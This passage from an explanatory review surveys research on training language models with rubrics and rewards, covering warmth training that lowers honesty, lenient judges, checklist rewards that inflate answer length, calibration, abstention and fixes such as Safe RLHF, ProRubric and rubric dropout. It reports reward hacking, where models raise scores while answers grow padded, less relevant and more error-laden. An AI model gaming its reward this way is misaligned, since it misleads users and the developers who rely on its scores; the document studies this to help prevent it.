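| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

MASK has only 125 prompts here, so the falls are about 29, 11 and 16 prompts. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent suggests that Llama's fall is well beyond what chance would explain, DeepSeek's is near the usual threshold for significance, and Qwen's could be due to chance.

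This experiment had no copy trained with an unchanged tone, a control that Shi and colleagues found missing from the earlier study, so they can't tell how much of the fall came from warmth. A shift in the data could explain part of the fall, because the ten datasets didn't include MASK. But the datasets didn't include TruthfulQA or TriviaQA either, and those scores barely moved.

The best available comparison is with the matched-tone models, which trained on the same prompts. They were more honest than the all-warm models in all three cases, both here and with the larger set of conversations. However, the answers differed in more than tone, since the firm ones were there to correct users' mistakes. The pattern is therefore evidence against being warm about everything, but it doesn't show that warmth makes models dishonest wherever they use it. With the larger set, the all-warm models were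 more honest than those trained on the original tone.

MASK also builds a conflict into its prompts. In one, the user asks for a persuasive article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. A model that writes the article is doing what the user asked, so part of the fall in honesty may come from models becoming more obedient.

### Rewarding empathy

Shi and colleagues' last experiment is more relevant to narrowed rubrics because it used a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimisation on 3,000 messages from people describing emotional situations. For each message, the model wrote eight replies, each with a short analysis of the user's feelings.

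A model judge scored three aspects of empathy: whether the analysis showed an understanding of the user's point of view, whether the reply expressed care well, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of these scores, an average that one low score pulls down sharply.

The reward had two smaller parts. The first subtracted 0.001 for every token beyond 768, up to about 0.26 because replies stopped at 1,024 tokens. The second, with a weight of 0.5, was the same judge's rating of the reply's effectiveness, clarity, efficiency, objectivity and accuracy. Accuracy therefore counted a little, but the judge had no reference answer to check it against, and messages about feelings probably gave it few facts to check.

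| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MASK honesty | 26% | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |

Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. This is what you would expect if accuracy declines when the reward gives it little weight, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one training run on one model. The drop in honesty amounts to seven or eight prompts and could easily be chance. The drop on TriviaQA, about 30 questions out of 500, is harder to dismiss, though exact-match scoring can penalise a correct answer for its wording. Accuracy on misconceptions and medical questions didn't fall.

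Shi and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between empathy and general abilities. But their objection to the earlier study also applies to this result. They did not train a second model on the same emotional messages with a different reward, so the change in data, rather than the reward, could have caused it.

### Getting more of both

Some results show that a model can learn to be more helpful and more truthful at once. InstructGPT probably became more truthful even though its raters put helpfulness first. In the simulated shop, chatbots improved on both customer satisfaction and the value of purchases when the simulated customers learned the outcome before rating them.

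Instructions alone can also improve both helpfulness and truthfulness. Shi and colleagues gave two models different standing instructions, without further training. The table shows the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA and empathy on the counselling test.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy, empathy | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy, empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and avoid emotional language | 74.3%, 3.47 | 82.0%, 3.67 |
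| Put accuracy first, and be warm where appropriate | 79.9%, 3.78 | 85.3%, 3.79 |
| Put emotional connection above everything | 67.7%, 4.69 | 81.1%, 4.73 |

The instruction to put accuracy first made both models more accurate and more empathetic than the unemotional instruction did. Making warmth the top priority raised empathy much further, but it clearly lowered Llama's accuracy and barely lowered GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's score on a mathematics test fell from 91.5% to 88.6% under the accuracy-first instruction.

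A rubric that rewards only factual accuracy has the opposite problem from one that omits it, because it leaves out helpfulness. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that relying only on an automatic factuality score can make answers less detailed or less relevant. A model can avoid errors by making very few claims.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out an ideal goal that includes both:

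$$U = \alpha \cdot \text{recall} + \beta \cdot \text{precision} + \gamma \cdot H$$

Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes, precision is the share of its claims that are true, and $H$ is overall quality, including clarity and following instructions. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each counts.

Suppose there are four facts worth telling someone about leftover rice. An answer that gives only one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, while an answer that gives all four and adds one false claim has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. The short answer scores higher on precision alone. If recall and precision count equally and $H$ is the same for both answers, the longer one scores higher, 1.8 to 1.25. An answer with all four facts and no false claim scores highest, at 2.0. Detail and accuracy conflict here only if the model can't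 tell which of its claims is false.

### Where each claim holds

Helpfulness and truthfulness conflict when someone wants comfort that the facts don't support, or asks outright for something false. They rarely conflict on questions like the one about geraniums, where a warm answer can contain the same facts as a plain one.

Raters reward false answers mainly when they can't tell that the answers are false. Helpfulness and truthfulness therefore conflict most when checking an answer takes expertise, time or information that raters lack, and much less when raters can see the error themselves.

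Nothing here shows that training a model to be more helpful must make it less accurate. The evidence of lost accuracy is strongest for models that are warm about everything, especially when they give open-ended answers and the user already believes something false. A developer who trains a model on a rubric for warmth alone should therefore expect more errors when users hold false beliefs than when they ask plain questions, and a test made up only of plain questions could miss the problem.

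## Training on explicit criteria and the qualities they omit

The warmth experiments mostly taught models a style by imitation, whereas training on a checklist rewards the listed qualities and leaves the rest of the answer free to change. Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens to the rest of the answer and called the problem reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the answers.

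The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own checklist from the RubricHub dataset, and a model judge marked which criteria an answer met. They trained on each subject twice, once with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other training settings the same.

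A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded answers from different points in training. The panel's verdicts, which had no influence on training, helped the researchers distinguish the training judge's mistakes from gaps in the checklists.

### Judges that give credit too easily

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. On medical questions, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 before training to a peak of 0.38, then slipped to 0.36.

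Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the judge had just started to credit. The share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected grew during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The judges often credited answers that met only part of a requirement or only implied a required statement. They also credited statements that were merely on the right topic. For example, if the rice checklist required an answer to explain that reheating doesn't remove the toxins, a judge might credit any answer that mentioned toxins. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was similar for both models.

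Training a larger model didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the rejected share of new credit again rose by about 25 points. A newer judge may not solve it either. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on the medical benchmark HealthBench, with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose while a stronger panel's scores fell, and part of the reward was for content missing entirely from the answers.

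The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria, scoring agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credit that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been deserved.

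The case against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it is supported by an outside test, HealthBench, which grades answers by criteria that physicians wrote. The original model scored 21.4%. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

### Higher marks for worse answers

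Even with the better judge, the answers got worse in ways that the checklists mostly did not cover. On 500 questions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the original model. When given the checklists, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without them it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

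Mistakes by the training judge can't explain this reversal, since the same three models judged both times. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the checklists. The table gives the averages, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
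| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Each panel member separately gave lower ratings for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness after training.

The losses were larger with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. In the medical runs, GPT-5.4's rating of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Using the stronger judge avoided more than half of the loss in both subjects. But even in the best of the four runs, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original.

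Mahmoud and colleagues call the judging without checklists "rubric-free", but the panel still had detailed instructions. The prompt defined five qualities, called for a count of false claims, and specified that an answer listing many items but getting several wrong should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. That last rule is sensible for medical advice, but it comes close to describing how the trained model's answers differed from the original's. If simply asked to pick the better answer, the panel might have rated the long answers higher. So the 85.8% and the 78.4% come from two rubrics, and only one gives much weight to errors and padding.

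### A reward for adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 checklist criteria from 500 questions by what the judge must check. Criteria that require the answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require it to avoid a fault carried 8.6%. Ryu and colleagues report the same imbalance in RubricHub. The table shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B.

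| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

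These checklists did reward some accuracy, with nearly half of the weight given to stating specific facts, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. But criteria against errors carried only 3.6% of the weight, so false claims elsewhere in an answer could go unpenalised. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

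The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, perhaps because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. The total score rose by 13.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from criteria about what to include. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The original model could already meet most of the criteria if it was shown them. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the checklist in its prompt, the panel gave its answers to medical questions an average score of 0.75, about twice the peak that training reached with GPT-4o-mini. During training, the model answered without seeing the checklist, so it had to learn what checklists tend to require. Covering more facts is a good strategy when the model can't see which ones will count.

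Some criteria don't describe things worth including. Of the criteria that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reweights in one experiment, 11.3% duplicate others, 7.2% concern formatting and 2.6% concern needless tests.

Including a quality in the rubric doesn't guarantee that it will improve. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a run in which the total reward kept rising while the reward for communication style stagnated and the reward for conciseness steadily declined. A model can lose points for brevity and still raise its total if longer answers earn more points on other criteria.

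### More errors or less reliable claims

The 0.85-point drop in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that the trained model's claims were less reliable. The panel rated each answer by its number of errors, giving 7 for none, 5 for one or two, and 3 for three or four. An answer with 10 claims, one of them wrong, would get a 5. At the same error rate, an answer with 28 claims would have about three errors and get a 3.

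Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 questions at eight points in training. They compared answers to the same question so that hard questions wouldn't distort the result. Answers that met more of the criteria about what to include made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01).

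Whether accuracy declined therefore depends on whether you count errors per answer or per claim. A patient who follows every suggestion in an answer is worse off with three errors than with one, but someone looking for a single fact runs about the same risk as before. Step 4 of the argument, that answers with more reward are less often accurate, is plausible here if "accurate" means free of errors, but the evidence doesn't support it for the average claim.

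The explanation based on the checklists' weights is also unproven. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on checklists with a different balance, so they can show only that the losses accompanied the gains on criteria about what to include. They trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. The comparison with medical experts covered only verdicts on single criteria, so nobody knows whether doctors or patients would share the panel's overall preference for the original answers.

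The same medical model's scores fell less on HealthBench's questions, by 0.42 points for factual correctness, 0.27 for relevance and 1.38 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the model never trained on those criteria, so they can't be why its answers changed less. A more likely reason is that its answers to these questions became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original questions.

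### Removing factuality from the reward

Isolating the effect of leaving a quality out means training the same model with and without that quality among the training criteria. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, using T5-large, a long obsolete model. They trained it to answer ambiguous factual questions in a few sentences, using passages supplied with each question.

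Crowdworkers marked the errors in the model's answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of three qualities. The relevance model was trained to detect irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The factuality model was trained to detect sentences that were incorrect or unsupported by the passages. The completeness model estimated how much of the necessary information an answer contained.

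They trained the language model on all three rewards together, then repeated the training, leaving out one reward each time. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of text that the reward models classified as error-free. Completeness is an average score with no natural units.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
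| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Factuality rose by 9 points when training included the factuality reward and fell 9.5 points below its starting level when it didn't. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of the argument that a quality declines when the training criteria exclude it, and it supports that argument.

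Wu and colleagues noticed that the T5 model trained without the factuality reward tended to answer the question directly instead of drawing on the passages, which caused many hallucinations. Its answers also became shorter, whereas answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs gained errors as they got longer. Length itself seems to matter less than what the remaining criteria encourage the model to do. Rewarding relevance, for example, discouraged T5 from using the passages that would have kept it accurate.

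In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues kept all three rewards and changed only the weight for relevance, leaving the weights for factuality and completeness constant. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised factuality on the test questions from 76.0% to 86.0%. A developer can therefore change a model's factuality considerably without changing the factuality reward or its weight.

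Relevance also fell sharply when the reward left it out, because the model copied long stretches of the passages. Completeness rose slightly without a reward of its own, from 0.065 to 0.123, though it would have risen more with one. The omitted quality therefore ended below its starting level in two of the three cases.

The size of the drop in factuality is uncertain. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and its mistakes were often on sentences that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it, so a model that stopped copying might look less accurate than it was. More than 80% of the factual errors crowdworkers marked were in direct answers, not in background information. Cutting the background would therefore raise the share of sentences with errors even if the direct answers were no worse. As with GopherCite, "factual" meant that a claim agreed with the supplied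 text, so a true claim from the model's own knowledge could count as an error.

#### The missing experiment

Wu and colleagues removed factuality by switching off a reward, not by telling raters to ignore it. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some raters to ignore accuracy, then trained a separate model on each set of ratings. Ouyang and colleagues changed what they asked contractors to prioritize, but only between training and the final evaluation, so they had no second model to compare.

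The ablation probably exaggerates the effect of such an instruction. Switching off the factuality reward model removes the factuality signal completely, whereas raters who notice a falsehood may still mark the answer down for something else. Raters without such an instruction seem to protect factuality somewhat. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on the overall preferences of crowdworkers, who compared answers based on all the errors they could find, factuality on the test questions rose from 74.9% to 78.1%, while relevance fell from 51.3% to 48.2%.

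### Rewards for a correct final answer

If the problem comes from leaving qualities out of the criteria, rewarding only accuracy should affect other qualities too. Developers often train models this way on mathematics and programming, because a computer can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the program against tests. Such a reward ignores whether anyone can follow the reasoning, whether the model's confidence matches how likely it is to be right, and whether its responses acknowledge when it lacks an answer.

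#### Readable reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from a reward with two equal parts, one for correct answers and one for following a required format, which included placing the reasoning between markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

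DeepSeek gives no readability scores for R1-Zero. The nearest measurement comes from a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which also mixed languages during this kind of training. Its language consistency gradually deteriorated. When DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, consistency stayed stable, and the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

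Other unrewarded qualities did not get worse. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first trained the model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning focused on reasoning, with the extra reward for language consistency. The table compares the model before and after that reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
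| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judge's preferences) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard (a model judge's preferences) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Only the ArenaHard score fell. The gain on SimpleQA may be partly a recovery, since R1-Zero, which skipped the imitation stage, scored 30.3. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training damages whatever the reward leaves out. Following instructions and recalling facts don't interfere with solving a mathematics problem, and may even help.

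DeepSeek also saw the opposite problem when it trained a model on a learned helpfulness reward. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

#### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how rewarding only correctness affects calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

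Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The model in the last row of the table was also rewarded for accurate confidence during training.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
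| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its calibration improved on questions similar to those it was trained on and got worse on the other datasets. After training, it got 37% of the similar questions wrong, with a calibration error of 0.37, and 46% of the questions in the other datasets wrong, with an error of 0.46. It would get exactly these results if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. Before training, its average confidence was apparently about 93%, so it seems to have become slightly more confident everywhere. Its accuracy rose enough to make up for this on similar questions, but hardly rose at all on the other datasets.

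The untrained model's confidence was already almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so its calibration could not get much worse. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty first helped only slightly, reducing calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34 on questions similar to those in training and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other questions.

A reward for correctness alone scores a lucky guess as highly as a well-founded answer. To change this, Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, its average reward without the penalty is 0.2, whatever confidence it states. With the penalty, the average is −0.6 if it states 100% confidence and 0.04 if it states 20%. Damani and colleagues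 prove that the combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. In their experiment, training with this reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on questions similar to the training questions.

#### Saying "I don't know"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with missing information or the question of where all aliens are located.

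All four models answered "I don't know" less often after training. On the unanswerable word problems in one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of such answers fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or lower.

This is unsurprising, because a correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. On any problem the model had some chance of solving, guessing earned more on average than saying "I don't know." Readability is different because a model can write a readable solution and still earn the full reward, whereas it can't say "I don't know" and also give the correct answer. Training on solvable problems therefore discourages "I don't know," even though the reward doesn't penalize it.

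Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now gave that reply on 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85%, versus 90% after ordinary training. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

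The test gave credit only for the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box. A model that explained in other words why a problem had no solution would have failed, so some of the decline may come from using the phrase less often rather than from recognising fewer unsolvable problems. The five tests with answerable questions were all mathematical, so they can't show whether the model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions would also refuse answerable ones.

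*TruthRL* (2025) compares three ways of scoring a model's admission that it doesn't know an answer. Penalising the admission led to more hallucination, while rewarding it led the model to abstain too often. A neutral reward gave the best balance.

#### True but unhelpful claims

Rewards for factual accuracy can omit helpfulness. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model trained with only a weak penalty for departing from the base model learned to avoid hallucinations by giving brief, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. With another factuality reward in the study, the model made correct but less relevant statements.

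A reward that counts true claims can make answers longer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines FactGRPO, a method whose reward depends mainly on the number of supported claims and only slightly on relevance. The reward rose as the model added true but irrelevant filler. The trained model answered 5.2% of the questions in a SimpleQA test correctly, up from 3.4% before training, but its score on TruthfulQA dropped sharply.

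## Ways to protect a quality that the rubric leaves out

The simplest way to protect a missing quality is to reward it. Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration, Song and colleagues rewarded saying "I don't know", and both qualities improved. But someone has to notice that the quality is missing and find a way to score it. If the reward is a sum of scores, a model can also make up for lower accuracy by scoring higher on something easier. Some remedies change how the scores are combined and others help developers find missing qualities, but few do both.

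### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted to make a chatbot more helpful without letting it give harmful answers. Their crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A detailed reply to someone asking how to become a serial killer could therefore rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

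The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model $C$, which should score harmful answers above zero, on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The chatbot's training then aims for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost within a limit:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training raises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$ while adjusting the weight $\lambda$. The weight goes up while $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is over the limit and down once it is under. It does the same job as the accuracy bonus in the earlier worked example, but nobody has to calculate its size in advance.

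After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the answers more helpful. The limit doesn't explain all of this improvement, because from the second round the researchers added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Their comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the limit. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100, and very low and very high ones improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but still not as well as the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4's judgements.

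Asking separate questions also made the ratings more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

Because the limit applies to the average harm score, many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and proposes a version that produces a model that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes a method that leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against the harm score as the model writes each answer.

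Dai and colleagues used their method to limit harm. It could also protect accuracy, but it would need a cost model that detects false claims, trained on labels from people who can spot them. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confident answers. With labels like theirs, a model could stay within the limit and still make false claims.

#### An order of priority

A stricter approach ranks the qualities, so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this for answers to questions about criminal law in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. Four language models answered 100 questions using sets of ten passages. Only half of the sets included the passage with the answer.

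When the passage was present, an attempted answer beat a refusal. If both models attempted an answer, the one more faithful to the passages won. Correctness decided the result only if they tied on faithfulness, and completeness only if they also tied on correctness. When the passage was missing, a refusal beat an attempted answer.

An answer therefore can't beat a more faithful one by being more thorough. But the order also ranks a wrong answer that the passages fully support above a right answer that they only partly support. A developer who cares most about accuracy would have to rank correctness higher, and would need reference answers to judge it.

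The rule produced 1,220 pairs of better and worse answers. Training on these pairs and similar general ones improved models' ability to pick the better answer by up to 25.6 percentage points. Much of the gain depended on balancing the lengths of the better and worse answers. Franzone and colleagues tested only models that judge answers, so their results don't show whether a chatbot trained with such a judge would become more accurate.

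### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage from checklist rewards to the weighted sum. Under a sum, a correct decision to send a patient to hospital may add no more to the score than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists from RubricHub and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness was its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user. With the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that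 case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels that credit if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

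If the criteria are independent and the answer meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the gain in expected reward from improving that criterion is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = W \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W$ is the group's share of the total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose one group carries the whole reward and has three criteria, which the model meets with probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Improving the hard criterion pays 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per unit of probability, while improving an easy one pays 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Under a sum with equal weights, each would pay 0.33. Grouping therefore makes the hard criterion three times as valuable as an easy one.

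The drawback is that a model may rarely receive a reward. If it meets the hard criterion only 5% of the time, about 4% of its answers meet all three criteria. About 72% of batches of eight answers would then contain no such answer, leaving nothing for training to reinforce. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the batches had identical rewards.

The table shows the results for several versions of the reward, averaged over three training runs each.

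| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, while grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the criteria does cause some of the damage. But even ProRubric recovered less than 40%, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the checklists omit important faults could still account for much of the rest. ProRubric also still adds up the rewards from different groups, and its answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to about 9,800.

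The simplest method, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, gave the judge the whole checklist and asked for one score. It did about as well as ProRubric in medicine. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2. Developers have to generate ProRubric's groups only once per question, before training, but the researchers didn't measure whether judging the groups takes more compute.

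A model trained without any reward, by imitating example answers released with the medical dataset, scored even higher on appropriateness, at 66.3. However, its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's model stayed at 65.1%.

Grouping can't protect a quality that no criterion covers, and it can make the scoring worse. On the shortened rice checklist, the wrong answer meets all three criteria and the right one meets only one. If the three form a single group, the wrong answer still gets 1.0, but the right one drops from 0.4 to 0. A failure clause about unsafe advice would reduce the wrong answer's score to 0 as well, but someone would have to think of including it. In the medical experiments, removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

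### Dropping criteria at random

A model can also learn phrases or layouts that reliably win credit from the judge. If every checklist asks for a well-organised answer, opening with bullet points may earn credit whatever they contain. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random part of the checklist at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

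They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science checklists, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a different set of questions. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
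|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak and did little to raise the peak. A developer who tracked the stronger judge's scores and kept the best version of the ordinary model would have lost almost nothing in medicine and about two points in science. Dropout is still useful to someone who can't run those checks, since it takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge. But dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse late scores than dropping none.

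Dropout can't replace a missing criterion, because a quality that earns nothing under the full checklist also earns nothing under any part of it. By Yang and colleagues' own calculation, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies an answer's average lead over the other answers by $1 - f$ before the scores are put on a common scale, so the same answers still lead on average.

Dropout adds more noise to some answers' scores than to others. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If half of the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first leads by either 0 or 4, while the second usually leads by 1 to 3. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better on many criteria than from answers that are better on only one.

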